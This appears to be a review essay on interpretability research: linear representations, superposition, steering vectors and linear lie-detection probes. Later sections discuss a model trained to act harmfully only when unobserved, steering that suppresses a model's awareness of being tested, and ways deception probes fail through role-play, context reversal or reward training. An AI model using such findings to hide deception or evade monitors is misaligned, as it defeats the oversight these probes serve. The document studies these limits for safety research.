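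Concepts may also be more likely to be stored linearly if they appear often in the training data. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which Merullo and colleagues found a linear map from a model's representation of a subject to its representation of a related object. The map existed for pairs that often appear together in training text, such as countries and their capitals, but they found none for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. This is only a correlation, but it fits Millidge's remark in the comments that networks can use nonlinear representations for what they merely memorise, because memorised answers don't have to generalise. If the pattern holds more widely, linear tools will work worst on concepts that people seldom write about.

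### What linear tools miss

The literature leans towards linear findings, as one would expect from the essay's own failure case and Furman's worry about linear tools. Lee and colleagues list more than thirty papers that assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method, eleven that offer supporting examples, and six that offer counterexamples. Csordás and colleagues also looked for linear subspaces first, and the onion representation was their third hypothesis.

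Researchers can sometimes overcome this bias. Linear probes clearly failed on black and white in Othello, which prompted the search for a better description. Engels and colleagues found their circles with sparse autoencoders, even though these are built on the linear hypothesis. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Several of the listed directions lay close together, and the circle appeared when the researchers examined them as a group. Linear tools can therefore expose a curved representation if it occupies a small subspace and someone looks at the whole subspace, but an onion representation would be much easier to miss.

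Millidge also warned that training models to look good on interpretability tools may cause a worse failure, by pushing dangerous behaviour into nonlinear representations that the tools can't detect. These findings don't rule that out, because none of the models had been trained that way.

### More concepts than dimensions

Even if every concept were a direction, the directions would overlap. For example, three concepts can be stored in a plane with their directions 120° apart. If only the first is active, it reads as 1 along its own direction and as cos 120° = −0.5 along each of the other two. ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so the readings match the input exactly. If two concepts are active, each of them reads as only 0.5. If all three are active, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are active at once.

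Millidge thought that once researchers solved superposition, little else would stand in the way of a complete understanding of networks. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how much of it a network can tolerate. Suppose a layer with d dimensions stores m concepts, of which at most k are active at once. If you choose the directions at random, two of them typically overlap by about 1/√d, or 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. The interference from k active concepts can add up, so to keep the total error below ε, every overlap must be below ε/k. The largest overlap grows only as √(log m / d), and setting this equal to ε/k gives, apart from constants,

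d ≈ k² · log m / ε²

A layer can store a very large number of concepts, because squaring that number only doubles the dimensions needed. Doubling k, the number of concepts active at once, quadruples the dimensions needed. Garg and colleagues proved that no arrangement needs far fewer dimensions if the concepts are read linearly. If they are read nonlinearly, the dimensions needed grow roughly in proportion to k instead of k².

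Garg and colleagues assume linear storage throughout, so their results don't settle the commenter's guess that directions are the most robust way to store overlapping concepts. They show that linear reading needs more dimensions than nonlinear reading, so a network short of dimensions would do better to read nonlinearly. But the efficient nonlinear method solves an optimisation problem for every input, while a neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. Garg and colleagues show that adding a cutoff and a nonlinear function to that sum barely helps. The most convincing reason for networks to use directions is probably that the next layer can read them in one step, though this applies only to concepts the next layer needs.

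Their work also shows that "the direction" of a concept can mean either the vector that adds the concept to the activations or the vector used to measure it. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activations and "happy" adds (1, 1). To measure "cat" without interference from "happy", you have to use (1, −1), which is 45° away from the vector that adds "cat". So the best vector for detecting a concept may be a poor one for steering it.

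### Are single neurons already readable?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. One well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view, which he had helped establish, was mostly mistaken. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found that, by its most generous measure, only 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

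Other recent work suggests the same. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), research from Anthropic's fellows programme, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron adds "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which eases the concern raised by the commenter's report that the best direction for a concept drifts from layer to layer.

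The 90% figure is imprecise, as Cammarata admits, because it depends on how many weak activations you include and on what you count as one job. He describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", and he treats this as one concept with offshoots. A definition this broad accounts for some of the apparent tidiness. The companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, has firmer tests. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%, and short written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire, compared with random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do mix concepts.

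All this is encouraging for Millidge's hypothesis, because a neuron always writes along the same vector, so every readable neuron supplies a readable direction. But superposition remains. In the smallest GPT-2, 36,864 feed-forward neurons write into the same 768 dimensions, so their vectors have to overlap even if each neuron responds to only one concept. People usually apply probes and steering vectors in that shared space.

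The overlap may also get harder to manage as models grow. A LessWrong post by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. If that number is even a rough guide to how many concepts are active at once, then k is growing, and linear reading is most sensitive to growth in k.

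## Whether linear methods give control and lie detection

Millidge advised alignment researchers to stop fighting neural networks and start using their convenient properties. He complained that almost everyone in the field assumes networks are bad, just "giant inscrutable matrices". Researchers therefore try to use as little neural network as possible, surround it with monitoring, or search inside it for circuits a person can follow. *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* argues that this makes the problem much harder than it needs to be. If concepts are directions, simple tools should give researchers a lot of control long before anyone fully understands a network. Millidge thought even superposition wouldn't prevent this, because training a vector to produce a behaviour also deals with the overlap between concepts.

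The October 2023 LessWrong post *Don't Dismiss Simple Alignment Approaches* lists recent successes of simple methods, including steering vectors and the linear board state in the Othello model, and credits Millidge with a strong case that networks are almost linear. Its author also suspected that all these methods were "still very far away from where we need to be", and that some might work well enough for people to rely on them and then fail. One commenter asked whether anyone had measured how linearity changes as models grow, which would help predict whether the methods will keep working. Someone suggested a way to measure it, but nobody gave figures.

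### Adding a vector

To make a steering vector, you usually start with two sets of prompts that differ in the behaviour you care about, such as honest and dishonest answers to the same questions. You run the model on both sets and average the activations at one layer for each set. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages. When the model answers a new prompt, you multiply the vector by a strength you choose and add it to the activations at that layer, and the later layers use the changed activations.

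Suppose the layer has only two dimensions, and the activations average (2, 1) for honest answers and (0, 1) for dishonest ones. The steering vector is the difference, (2, 0). Adding it to a new activation of (0.5, 3) gives (2.5, 3), which is further along the honest direction and otherwise unchanged. Adding three times the vector gives (6.5, 3), far beyond a typical honest answer. The later layers probably never received activations like this during training, which may be why strong steering tends to make models incoherent.

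Steering was new when the essay appeared. Alex Turner and colleagues had already steered a network that moves a mouse through a maze. They compared its activations on two views of the maze, identical except that one contained cheese, and subtracted the difference. In May 2023 they used a similar method on the language model GPT-2-XL, with vectors made from a few words of text rather than a large set of examples. These demonstrations showed that steering could work, but not how often. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that its effect varied a lot from prompt to prompt. It failed to change some behaviours, and on some prompts it had the opposite of the intended effect.

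### Steering against prompting

Prompting a model is a simpler way to change its behaviour than steering it. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 500 concepts, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. The steered model had to follow an ordinary instruction while including a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model gave each response three grades of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these grades, which is zero if any grade is zero.

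They also measured how well each method detects a concept in a text. The metric was AUC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to steer and detect | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
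| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting scored highest by a wide margin, and its lead was larger on the larger model. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to about 1.07 on the larger one, while the difference between averages scored about 0.24 on both.

ReFT-r1 also steers with a single vector, yet it scored more than twice as high as the difference between averages. Much of the simple method's weakness therefore comes from picking a poor direction when a better one often exists. This partly supports Millidge's idea of using training to find the direction. But training doesn't always help, since another trained vector came last, with a score of 0.026.

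The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts and among the worst for steering, as you would expect if the vector that measures a concept differs from the vector that adds it. But the detection scores are less impressive than they look, because just counting words scored 0.914. Most of these concepts must have been obvious from the text, which deception often isn't.

*AXBENCH* also tests steering on tasks where prompting works well. Any competent model will mention a bridge if asked, but a deceptive model may not become honest on request. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* makes this argument and offers an alternative to prompting. If a model rarely misbehaves, you may not have enough examples of its bad behaviour to calculate an average. You can instead use one prompt to train a vector that makes a chosen response more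 or less likely.

The post describes a test on a model that other researchers had trained to choose harmful options only when a scenario implied nobody was watching. A vector trained on one prompt where the model behaved well also worked on most test prompts. Adding it brought out harmful choices, and subtracting it suppressed them. This is the kind of control Millidge hoped for, though some training prompts produced much better vectors than others.

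### When steering fails

Methods that work on one model often fail on another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods related to steering vectors on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. One of them, DoLa, uses the logit lens from Millidge's list to compare the next-word probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier layer. It favours words that have gained probability, on the theory that factual knowledge builds up gradually through the layers. On a truthfulness test, DoLa raised the accuracy of the original 7-billion-weight Llama from 26% to 32%, but it made little difference to most other models and lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%. In the models they plotted, right and wrong answers tended to become likely at the same layer, so comparing layers did little to distinguish them.

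The other two methods try to replace worked examples with a vector. If you show a language model five pairs such as hot–cold and big–small, it will usually give the opposite of the next word. Adding a function vector, built from the model's activations on such examples, should produce the same behaviour without the examples. With the best settings for each case, function vectors recovered at least 90% of the accuracy achieved with five examples in 52% of model-task combinations. With the default settings, they did so in only 20%. The third method replaces the activations instead of adding to them, and reached the same 90% threshold in 35% of combinations.

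Some steering failures are predictable. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about its behaviour and personality. For each question, Braun took the difference between the activations for the two answers, then averaged these differences to get the steering vector. Steering worked better when the differences pointed in roughly the same direction. For example, (2, 0.2) and (2, −0.2) average to (2, 0), which is within 6° of both. But (2, 0) and (0, 2) average to (1, 1), which is 45° from each and may represent neither well.

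Steering also worked better when the two groups of activations were further apart along the vector, relative to the spread within each group. For example, if the group averages are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If each standard deviation is 2, the ratio is 1 and the groups overlap heavily.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. This fits the results, but scattered differences could also mean that the questions mix several behaviours, each with its own direction. Both measures are useful either way, because you can calculate them before steering.

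*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes a small 2026 experiment that raises the worry that steering gets harder as models grow. This would matter for safety tests in which researchers use steering to stop a model from noticing that it is being tested. As a stand-in for the false belief that no test is happening, the experiment used steering to try to make Gemma 3 models say that a caracara, which is a falcon, is an owl. The steering vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and "hawk" in one sentence. At some steering strengths, the smaller models gave the wrong answer and could still solve simple programming problems. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two more questions, tried only on the three smaller models, showed the same trend.

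This evidence is thin because the vector came from one pair of words, and the author suspects that well-known facts are unusually hard to override because larger models store them more redundantly. Size did not stop Da Silva and colleagues' third method from working decently on all seven of the models with 13 billion weights or more. A commenter on the Gemma post used a different method to steer Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion weights and saw no clear limit.

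Another commenter suggested that larger models may store concepts along more complicated curves, in which case adding a vector would push the activations somewhere meaningless. Better methods might follow the curves. The author agreed that this was worth testing, but pointed out that safety would then depend on researchers continually finding better steering methods as models improve.

### Steering along a curve

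The days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle, show why the shape matters. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the straight path from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre. At that point the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, are both 0.81 away, almost as far as neighbouring days are from each other (0.87).

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared this straight path with one that follows the circle. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, averaged its activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. They then moved the activations from one day to another in small steps. The model's most likely answer passed through the days in order along the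 curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. In the demonstration that accompanies Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the straight path also produced words that aren't days.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured how much the model's answer probabilities under steering differed from those it produces without steering. For weekdays, the total difference was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, following the curve instead of the line reduced the difference by a factor of 2.8 on average.

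They also ran the comparison in reverse, specifying a natural sequence of answers and searching for activations that would produce it. These activations roughly retraced the curve, with a good match for weekdays and a weaker one for ages. A small network that predicts video of a car climbing a hill behaved similarly. Steering in a straight line from one position to another blurred the car and then made it jump, while steering along the curve moved it smoothly.

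Both paths start and end at the same points, though, so a straight line is fine if you only want to change Monday to Thursday. The curve helps with the values in between, but to use it you need to know their order and have examples of many of them. That is easy for ages, but it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for honesty. Wurgaft and colleagues didn't test honesty, refusal or any of the other behaviours that safety researchers most want to steer.

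### Lie detectors

The truth probe by Collin Burns and colleagues made Millidge's other hope, an internal lie detector, look realistic. The probe reads the model's activations for a statement and for its negation, and gives each a probability of being true. Its training uses no labels, but pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1 and keeps them away from 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 meet both conditions, while 0.9 and 0.9 fail the first and 0.5 and 0.5 fail the second.

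Truth isn't the only property that meets these conditions. If someone has an opinion on every statement, they agree with either the statement or its negation, so their agreement meets the conditions too. By the end of 2023, critics had argued that the method could easily find something other than truth. In one of their experiments, irrelevant words such as "banana" misled it. Others disputed that result, but even the person who wrote *Don't Dismiss Simple Alignment Approaches* accepted that the method had been less successful than hoped.

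Most later probes learn from labelled examples, and how well they work depends heavily on which examples are used. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 linear deception probes and attributed 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. The choice of layer and training data mattered much less. Using the single best probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUC by only 0.032, compared with 0.108 for using the best probe for each kind. The second figure is an upper limit because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. Some experiments on artificial data suggest that knowing the kind of deception in advance provides much of this gain. This could help a company worried about a specific kind, but a general lie detector also has to catch unexpected kinds.

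Probes also pick up things that merely accompany lying. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes earlier work in which linear probes confused falsehood with negation, so they failed when "The sky is green" became "The sky is not blue". Using two directions, one for truth and one for whether the sentence is negated, largely fixed this, and the method is still linear. The same paper notes that detectors often fail on new types of lie, particularly when nothing in the conversation gives the lie away, which is when you would most want to look inside the model. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes on models playing characters who say false things, and reports that role-play can defeat them.

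### A truth direction that reverses

Role-play can even reverse a probe's readings. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual answers from false ones. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each possible answer and calculated a margin, which is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the false one. For "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", scores of 3 for "no" and −2 for "yes" would give a margin of 5. A negative margin means that the false answer scored higher than the factual one.

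Telling the model that it was "opposite day", with a couple of examples, was enough to make the margin negative. The researchers then added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data, which produced a direction that stayed correct in both settings. Next, they replayed a conversation in which the AI talks about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe still worked on general science questions, but its margin became negative on questions about chakras. The model's own accuracy fell from 78% to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on the general ones.

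When the model voiced both sides of a debate about whether it was conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. Stories that were clearly science fiction had much less effect. Perhaps the direction represents something like "what the current character would say is true", much as the Othello model's direction for "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. If so, Gemma's representation could be perfectly linear and the probe would still fail as a lie detector.

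Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and didn't show that the model uses this direction to choose its answers. But the reversals were stronger in the 27-billion-weight model than in the 12-billion one, and the 4-billion one barely changed, which is a bad sign for larger models. Burns's method also tended to do worse than chance on questions related to a long conversation. In some of Lampinen and colleagues' tests, the same steering push had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

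A reversed probe still separates truth from falsehood. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied models that answer truthfully in some contexts and falsely when the user claims to be a rival. Probes trained only on the truthful contexts had an AUC near zero on the false ones. They ranked almost every pair backwards, so flipping their outputs would have made them nearly perfect, but it is difficult to know when to flip them. Probes trained on both kinds of context reached an AUC of 1.000 at the final layer, so one linear direction separated truth from falsehood in both. But Lampinen and colleagues also trained a probe on two contexts, and it still reversed in a third.

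Millidge's worry about training models against interpretability tools applies to probes, but probes can also fail when a model isn't trained against them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which ordinary reward training, with no probe involved in the training, lowered probes' average AUC on unfamiliar material to 0.376, which is worse than guessing.
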